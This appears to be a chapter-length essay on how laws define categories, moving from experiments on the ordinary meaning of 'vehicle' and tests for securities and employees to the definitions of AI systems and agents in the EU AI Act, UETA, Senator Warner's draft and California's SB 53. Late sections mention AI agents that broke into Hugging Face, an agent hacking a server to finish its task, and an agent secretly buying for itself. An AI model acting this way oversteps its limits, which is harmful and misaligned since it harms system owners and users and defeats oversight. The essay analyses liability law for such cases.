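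In the first experiment, 206 people recruited online decided whether each of ten things was a vehicle. One group used their own understanding of the word. A second group saw only a dictionary definition, and a third saw only corpus results, namely the words that most often appear near "vehicle" and some example sentences. For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the made-up word "ailac", which prevented them from relying on what they already knew about vehicles.

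Most people who used their own understanding, and most who were given the dictionary definition, said that bicycles, airplanes and golf carts are vehicles. Most people who were given the corpus results said they aren't, and only about half of that group said that a bus is a vehicle.

Tobia suspected that corpora mainly reveal a word's typical uses. He taught another 82 people the difference between a typical member of a category and something that is only technically a member, then asked them to rate the same ten things in both ways. He compared these ratings with how often each of the earlier groups had answered yes:

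| | Correlation with "prototypical vehicle" | Correlation with "technically a vehicle" |
|---|---|---|
| People using their own understanding | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| People using the dictionary | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| People using the corpus | 0.93 | 0.72 |

These figures are rough because they cover only ten items, but the first row supports Hampton's point that membership and typicality are different judgments, since people's yes-or-no answers followed the "technically" ratings almost exactly. It also suggests why corpus searches can mislead a judge. People seldom write "vehicle" when they mean a horse-drawn carriage, but they still consider a carriage a vehicle.

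The third experiment had 25 items and included 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public. The three groups gave very similar answers, so legal training doesn't seem to change people's idea of a vehicle much. They were also uncertain about the same items, with about half of each group saying that a canoe is a vehicle.

The tools again led people away from ordinary judgments. All the judges who used their own understanding called a bus a vehicle, compared with 68% of those who had only the corpus results. About 8% of the first group called a pair of crutches a vehicle, compared with 32% of those who had only the dictionary definition. That definition was "a means of carrying or transporting something", with a second sense of "carrier", and most judges who used it also called a baby carrier worn on the shoulder a vehicle.

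To calculate how often each tool gave the wrong answer, Tobia had to decide how many people must call something a vehicle before it counts as one. He tried three thresholds. These are the average error rates for judges:

| | At least 50% must agree | At least 75% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 30% | 23% | 21% |
| Dictionary | 30% | 43% | 51% |

As the threshold rises, fewer things count as vehicles, so the dictionary, which people applied broadly, looks worse and the corpus looks better. At 50% the two tools are equally unreliable, so we can't tell from these results which one a judge should prefer.

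Tobia points out that these rates don't measure how often judges make mistakes in court, because judges know which word they are interpreting and what the dispute is about. The rates also depend on the items tested. He added things like crutches and a zip line because he expected the dictionary to wrongly include them, and a list with more cars and trucks would have made the dictionary look more accurate. But a fourth experiment, with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon", "furniture" and "food", also found large differences between ordinary judgments and both tools.

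Tobia suggests that the wording of a rule can indicate how broadly to read it. A ban on "any and all vehicles" plausibly covers bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" might cover only things fairly similar to cars. If "vehicle" can be broad in one rule and narrow in another, a survey of what people call a vehicle can't settle what either rule covers.

A survey also can't establish whether people expect words in laws to have their ordinary meanings. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* argues for a presumption that these words have legal meanings, and challenges the claim that judges give people fair notice by following the ordinary meaning of a law's words. If readers expect special definitions, California's treatment of frogs may be less misleading than it seems.

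### A legal test of family resemblance

Some legal tests are openly cluster concepts, and one uses Wittgenstein's phrase "family resemblance". In *Reves et al. v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether certain promissory notes were securities and therefore covered by federal laws against investment fraud. A farmers' cooperative with about 23,000 members had sold the notes to the public as an "Investment Program". The notes paid more interest than local banks did, and holders could redeem them on demand. When the cooperative went bankrupt in 1984, more than 1,600 people held notes worth $10 million. They sued its auditor, saying that honest accounts would have warned them.

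Congress had defined "security" with a long list of instruments that includes "any note". Read literally, this would cover a note signed to buy a sofa on credit. *When Is a Note a Security?* describes how lower courts, without guidance from the Supreme Court on notes, developed their own tests. Some used a test with four fixed conditions that the Supreme Court had written for another item on the list, the "investment contract". It required an investment, in a common enterprise, with a reasonable expectation of profits, from other people's efforts. The appeals court applied this test and decided that the cooperative's notes weren't securities.

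The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach for notes and adopted the "family resemblance" test instead. A court starts by presuming that a note is a security. The presumption fails if the note strongly resembles something on a list of notes that are not securities, such as those for home mortgages, consumer purchases and ordinary bank loans to businesses. If it doesn't resemble any of them closely enough, the court can consider adding a new kind of note to the list. The same four factors guide both steps:

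| Factor | The cooperative's notes |
|---|---|
| Why would a reasonable seller and buyer make the deal? | The seller wanted to raise money for its business, and the buyers wanted to earn interest. |
| How widely does the seller offer the notes? | It offered them to members and the general public. |
| What would the public reasonably expect? | The advertisements called them investments. |
| Does anything else make the notes much less risky, such as another set of regulations? | They had no insurance, collateral or other federal regulation. |

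All four factors favoured calling the notes securities. The test works much like an exemplar account, except that the remembered cases are all notes that are not securities. Unlike Wittgenstein's account of games, it has factors that specify which resemblances matter and a presumption that determines what happens when no resemblance is strong. But the judges gave the factors no weights, so the test doesn't settle whether a note is a security when only a few rich investors can buy it but everyone regards it as an investment.

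The judges accepted that people may not know whether a note is a security when they issue it. They thought this uncertainty had an advantage, because dishonest sellers could invent instruments that fell just outside a more exact definition.

The same law also excluded notes with a maturity of nine months or less, a condition that looks exact. The auditor argued that if holders can demand their money immediately, the notes mature immediately. Five of the nine judges disagreed, because a holder might not ask for the money until years later. The other four thought "maturity" had been a technical term for centuries, and legal dictionaries of the time defined it as the date when a note becomes due.

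All nine judges agreed about the vague test but split five to four over the exact number. The case shows that a number settles little when people disagree about what to count. One case can't show that cluster tests usually produce more agreement, especially as these notes were an easy case on all four factors.

### Who is an employee?

California moved in the opposite direction when it changed how it distinguishes employees from independent contractors. Employees are entitled to a minimum wage, overtime pay and other protections that contractors mostly lack. From 1989 the state's courts used a test from a case about cucumber pickers, *S. G. Borello & Sons v. Department of Industrial Relations*. The main factor was whether the business had the right to control how the worker did the job. Courts also considered about a dozen other factors, such as who supplied the tools, how much skill the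 work took, how long it lasted, whether the business paid by the hour or by the job, and whether the worker could make a profit or take a loss.

In 2018 the California Supreme Court decided a case about delivery drivers, *Dynamex Operations West v. Superior Court*, and adopted a simpler test for wage claims. A law passed in 2019 extended the new test to most other employment protections. A worker is now an employee unless the business proves all three of these conditions:

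- A: the worker is free from the business's control, both under the contract and in fact;
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the business;
- C: the worker is customarily engaged in an independent trade, occupation or business of the same kind.

The term "contractor" now has a classical definition. If a business clearly fails any of the three conditions, the worker is an employee. To illustrate condition B, the court said that a plumber who repairs a leak in a shop's bathroom is doing work outside the shop's usual business, while a seamstress who makes dresses at home for a clothing company is doing work within the company's usual business. Under the old test, the seamstress's choice of hours might have counted toward classifying her as a contractor, and a court would have had to weigh it against everything else.

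The new test left a gray area in the phrase "usual course of the business". Uber argued that its business was a technology platform that connects drivers with passengers, and that driving was therefore outside it. Most passengers would probably find this a strange description of a taxi ride, but a judge can't reject it without deciding how to describe the company's business. The old test raised the same sort of question.

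The new test also covered many people whom the legislature didn't want to treat as employees. The 2019 law exempted doctors, lawyers, accountants, hairdressers and others, mostly by applying the old test to them if they met certain conditions. For freelance writers, the old test applied only if they sent a publication no more than 35 pieces a year. Writers protested, and in 2020 the legislature removed that limit and added more exemptions, including some for musicians. The same year, voters approved Proposition 22, which let app-based driving companies treat their drivers as contractors under certain conditions. California therefore uses a short definition for many workers and the old cluster test for many others, with a long list of exemptions that determines which test applies.

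The two supreme courts disagreed about which kind of test is easier to evade. The *Reves* court feared that sellers would design notes to avoid an exact definition, while the *Dynamex* court feared that businesses would exploit a vague test by arranging the factors in their favour. Both could be right, because how easy a test is to evade depends partly on who has the burden of proof. Both courts presumed that the law applied and made the seller or the business show otherwise, which discourages evasion under either kind of test.

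### Where the gray area goes

A definition with fixed conditions moves the gray area into the terms that state those conditions. Whether the gray area shrinks depends first on whether people can check those terms more reliably than the original word. "Under 17" is easier to apply than "immature", but "free from control" is only a little easier than "contractor". Suppose a hospital requires human supervision for any program that can change a patient's record without a staff member confirming the change. The hospital no longer has to decide which programs are agents, but if a nurse clicks "confirm" 200 times an hour without reading anything, it has to decide whether that counts as confirming.

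The size of the gray area also depends on how often cases clearly fail a condition. Suppose a definition has three independent conditions, and for each one 40% of cases clearly meet it, 40% clearly fail it and 20% are unclear. Then 21.6% of cases (0.6³) don't clearly fail any condition, and 6.4% (0.4³) clearly meet all three. That leaves 15.2% unclear, less than the 20% for any one condition alone. But if 80% of cases clearly meet each condition, 5% clearly fail it and 15% are unclear, the unclear share rises to 34.5% (0.95³ − 0.8³) for all three together. Adding vague conditions therefore shrinks the gray area when clear failures are common and enlarges it when they are rare.

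Officials can shrink the gray area further by settling a disputed term once and then following that decision. In *Reves*, Justice John Paul Stevens argued for keeping the lower courts' agreed reading of the nine-month exclusion, which limited it to short-term commercial borrowing. He said that people had relied on that reading and that Congress could change it if it was wrong. A lawyer who knew the earlier decisions could give a client a definite answer, even though the word "note" was no more precise than before.

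## How do current laws and bills define AI systems and AI agents?

Few US laws and court decisions explicitly mention AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Legislators have used different criteria to specify which systems a law covers. The European Union's definition describes how a system works. The test in a 2026 US Senate draft is whether a user has authorised the software, and the test in a California law is how much computation went into training the model.

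### The seven elements of the EU definition

The EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines in one long sentence. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements:

| Element | Kind of condition | How the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
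| Is a machine-based system | strict | Any hardware and software qualifies, and so do biological systems that can compute. |
| Is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | required, but graded | Some reasonable degree of independence is enough. |
| May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment | optional | The system may learn while in use, but doesn't have to. |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | required | Developers can write objectives into the system, or people can deduce them from its behaviour. |
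| Infers from its input how to generate outputs | strict | Rules written entirely by people are not enough. |
| Produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | required, with an open list | The four kinds differ in how much people are involved. |
| Produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments | required, but easy to meet | Digital spaces and data flows count as environments. |

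Only six of the definition's seven elements are conditions. Adaptiveness is optional, so deleting the phrase about it would not change which systems the definition covers.

In the definition, the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" works as a low threshold rather than a scale. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets it, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies the output. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand do not meet it. Greater autonomy can matter later, when a provider decides how much human oversight a system needs.

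The condition about objectives also excludes very little. If we may deduce a system's objectives from its behaviour, almost any system will meet the condition, because almost any behaviour achieves some goal. The intentional stance has the same problem. The Commission does distinguish a system's objectives from the purpose its provider intends. For example, a company's virtual assistant might have the objective of accurately answering questions about a set of documents, while its intended purpose is to help one department do its work.

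Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on whether it can infer. The Commission calls inference an "indispensable" condition and recognizes two main ways to meet it. A system can learn from data how to achieve an objective, as a spam filter does, or it can draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did.

### How strictly the conditions apply

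In its guidelines, the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and wants people to assess each system by its own characteristics. It also says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The elements also do not all have to be present throughout a system's life. The Commission distinguishes a building phase, before deployment, from a use phase, and an element may appear in one and not persist in the other. This matters for most learned systems. A spam filter, for example, learns to recognize spam during training and may then apply the same pattern unchanged for years, but it still meets the condition about inference.

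The definition is still classical in form, because a system without any autonomy or inference is not an AI system, whatever its other features. But the people who apply it have to decide what counts as inference, and the Commission's examples show how hard that is.

### Which simple systems fall outside?

The guidelines describe four kinds of system that can fall outside the definition:

- systems that speed up established methods of optimisation, such as a model that helps a satellite network allocate bandwidth;
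- basic data processing, such as a database search or a dashboard of sales figures;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula;
- simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

The Commission accepts that some of these systems can infer "in a narrow manner", but excludes them because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. This comes close to requiring adaptiveness, which the Commission had called optional.

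The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a method only does basic data processing. This criterion is odder, because we can't tell how a method works from its age, and neural networks will one day have been in use for many years too.

The chess program is the hardest exclusion to defend. Elsewhere, the guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference, along with systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts. A chess program searches, and its scoring formula may well contain what strong players know about the value of a bishop or an exposed king, so it fits this description of an AI system even though the guidelines exclude it.

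If we accept the exclusion, the EU definition leaves out a chess program whose scoring formula people wrote by hand, but covers the neural network that engineers trained to copy its moves, because the network learned from data. Only the program searches for winning moves and can respond to new rules, so on a structural account of goal-directedness, the definition leaves out the more goal-directed of the two. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because learned systems can be harder to check than hand-written ones, and legislators may have good reason to regulate them first.

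A functional definition doesn't have to make this distinction. Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, an AI system can use "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)" to help make decisions for objectives set by humans or machines. Both chess programs and the software in a digital thermostat would seem to qualify. The definition may be this broad because the bill deals with liability for harm, and someone hurt by a faulty program has little reason to care whether it learned its rules.

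The Commission's guidelines don't discuss AI agents as a separate category. Language-model agents and chatbots both easily meet the six conditions, which distinguish them only by kind of output. The Commission calls a recommendation a "decision" if it takes effect without anyone approving it, but a system needs only one kind of output to qualify. The Act draws one distinction that resembles the question of which part of a language model is the candidate for agency. According to its recitals, which explain the articles, a model isn't an AI system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

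The broad definition is less burdensome than it might be, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Other articles determine which systems face requirements, mainly by what people use them for.

### Electronic agents

American law has defined "electronic agent" since 1999, when the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) included a definition to explain how a computer could take part in making a contract. Nearly every state has adopted the act. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains almost the same definition. As quoted by Baker McKenzie, it defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing what it does.

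This definition doesn't mention learning, inference or goals. It depends on whether a human steps in, so a very simple program can qualify. A thermostat is literally an automated means that initiates an action, but this has no legal effect unless the thermostat takes part in a transaction. If its maker adds a sensor that orders heating oil when the tank is low, the householder will probably have to pay for the oil. Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if nobody on either side knew about it.

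The drafters had programs with preset instructions in mind, but their official comment acknowledged that programs might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. They recognized that their term was open-textured and chose to let courts interpret the definition accordingly if that happened. More than 25 years later, the definition still covers a language-model agent that books a flight, which is a good argument for defining a category by the role something plays rather than by how it works.

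In the older sense used in agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under their control, as an estate agent does for a seller. An electronic agent is not an agent in this sense. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law on the subject, classes a computer program as an instrument of its user. A company, however, can be an agent in the older sense. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let a job applicant argue that the company selling an AI hiring tool was the employer's agent.

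### Custodial user agents

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office released in June 2026, concerns software that shops, posts and manages accounts for people. It defines a "custodial user agent" as a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

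Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, also gives a more common definition, in which agents perceive their context, set and update goals, plan, and act through tools. The draft's definition includes none of these features and uses the word "agent" without explaining it. The draft would give users a right to send software of their choice to a platform and would require that software's providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The omission is reasonable for these purposes, because whether the user gave permission matters much more than whether the software plans.

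The definition resembles the relational view of agency, because a program stops being a custodial user agent when its user withdraws permission, even if the program itself hasn't changed. It also excludes the systems that have worried people most, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Nobody authorised those agents to deal with a platform on a user's behalf, so the draft's duties wouldn't apply to them.

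A harder case is an agent that has permission and then goes beyond it, because the sentence allows two readings. If "transparent" and "scope-limited" describe how the agent must behave, an agent that secretly buys things for itself may fall outside the definition and escape the duties that come with it. If they describe the permission, the agent is still covered. The second reading makes more sense, because requiring custodial user agents to keep records and follow directions would achieve little if an agent stopped being one by failing to do so.

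Warner introduced the bill in the Senate on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, and it is pending before the Commerce Committee. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out two gaps. The bill doesn't settle when an agent's actions legally bind its user, for example when someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one far more expensive than they expected. It also doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and visit the platform as the user. In the June draft, providers must register before their agents use the interface that platforms have to offer, so an agent working through the browser might do the same shopping without its provider registering.

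### Counting computation and revenue

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It defines an AI model by function, in wording close to the EU's, then narrows this to models with broad training data and a wide range of uses. Of these, a "frontier model" is one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it, including later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

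Developers can estimate training computation before they start. A common approximation for language models is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training text

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it isn't a frontier model under California's definition. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is covered.

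The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold of this kind, but for general-purpose models rather than AI systems. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Both models in the example exceed that threshold. The threshold settles most cases with little effort, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can correct wrong results by designating a model below the threshold or changing the threshold itself.

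### The test cases under four definitions

The bacterium and the corporation fall outside all four definitions. Nobody designed the bacterium, and a corporation acts through people, although it can be an agent in the older legal sense. Here is how the other four cases come out:

| | AI system (EU) | Electronic agent (UETA) | Custodial user agent (Warner's draft) | Frontier model (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
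| Thermostat | no, unless it learns from data | yes, read literally | no | no |
| Chess program | disputed if people wrote its scoring formula, yes if it learned to score positions | yes, read literally | no | no |
| Language model without tools | yes, once it has an interface | yes, when nobody reviews its replies | no | yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Language-model agent | yes | yes, when nobody reviews its actions | only with a user's authorisation to deal with a large platform | its model is, above 10²⁶ operations |

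None of the columns matches any of the earlier accounts of agency. The corporation, which was the clearest agent on every set of weights, doesn't appear here. Legislators didn't need to include it because the law already treats corporations as persons with their own duties.

The last two rows also differ from the earlier accounts, in which tools and memory made a large difference to whether a system acts on its surroundings and adjusts to results. Here they make no difference in the fourth column and hardly any in the first. Only the definition in Warner's draft separates the two systems sharply, since a model that can only return text can't deal with a platform. Connecting a chatbot to a bank account and an email address makes it much more like an agent without any additional training.

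A language-model agent can satisfy all four definitions at once, but for unrelated reasons: its model learned from data, nobody checks its actions, a user gave it permission, and its training was expensive. Someone who knows only that a system is an "electronic agent" can't infer that it is a frontier model, or even that it uses machine learning. The legal categories don't describe a natural kind, and the drafters didn't need a natural kind for their purposes.

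### Certainty against durability

As with other rules, the main advantage of a numerical threshold is that people can know in advance whether it applies to them. A developer can work out whether a planned model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, but might have to ask a lawyer whether a program "infers".

A developer can also keep its training computation just below the threshold, or train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which can pass on some of the larger model's abilities. SB 53 counts the computation used to train a model and later modify it, and it isn't obvious that this includes computation spent on the larger model. A threshold based on revenue misses a company with rich investors and few customers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a draft federal bill Anthropic has shared with members of Congress addresses this by also considering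 research spending. The bill would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

Numerical thresholds also go out of date, and can become either too high or too low. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year (an invented rate). If a model needs 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would need only 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below California's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips might take many unremarkable models above it. To address this, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, though the legislature would still have to act on the advice.

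A definition with an exact threshold may still need interpretation. Warner's draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US "customers or subscribers" in a month, so a platform's coverage could depend on whether people who watch videos without an account count as customers.

Functional definitions last longer, as UETA's shows, but they leave more for officials and courts to interpret, and the Commission's trouble with chess suggests that experts who apply the same words carefully can still contradict themselves. One compromise is to let a technical body work out the details. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for identifying AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Engineers can revise a standard more easily than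 Congress can amend a law. But these standards would be voluntary for most organizations, with pressure mainly on companies that bid for federal contracts, so keeping a definition current might mean making it largely optional.

The choice between a numerical threshold and a descriptive definition should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A crude threshold that catches a few harmless models does little damage if the duty is to publish a safety report. But people have a stronger claim to know beforehand what the law covers when the penalty is prison, and a definition that depends on words like "autonomy" is then harder to justify.

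### Regulation without a theory of goals

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which is not yet law. According to MeriTalk, the bill would extend the main federal law against hacking to make operators liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. It would also make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The penalties under discussion include prison.

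MeriTalk's summary doesn't include a definition of "AI agent", and much would depend on one. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports that the working definition at a panel in Washington that month was a system that can act autonomously, with a model that makes decisions and software that connects it to other systems. This definition would exclude a computer worm that spreads by fixed rules, even if the worm did more damage than an AI agent.

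The bill responds to a difficulty with existing law, which, as Dickinson Wright explain, generally applies only if someone gained access intentionally. If an agent breaks into a server because that was the quickest way to finish its task, the company may not have known, and the law doesn't recognize intentions in software. The part of the bill that covers developers avoids this problem because it depends on what the company knew and what precautions it took, and a court could decide both without deciding whether the agent wanted anything.

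MeriTalk's wording makes the operator's part less clear, because "recklessly" seems to describe the agent. Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a court that took the wording literally would have to ask whether a program knew about a risk. Hawley probably means that the people deploying the agents are reckless, since in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* he speaks of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way" and says of the agents that "they're a product". A company can be liable for a product that has no goals, as a car maker can be for faulty brakes.

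SB 53 has a similar provision. It requires large developers to assess several catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This lets officials discuss what a model did without calling it a criminal. But whether a killing is murder depends partly on the killer's intent, so someone would still have to decide what intent to attribute to the hypothetical human.

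Warner's draft goes furthest in describing software as if it had interests. It says a custodial user agent must not act in ways that "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", and must show the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Read literally, the first duty requires knowing what benefits a program. In practice, the question will usually be whether its provider gained, for example by steering a shopper towards a seller who paid for the sale. The draft also makes the provider answerable for a pattern of violations. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, similarly told the Washington panel that lawyers are coming for the company rather than the model.
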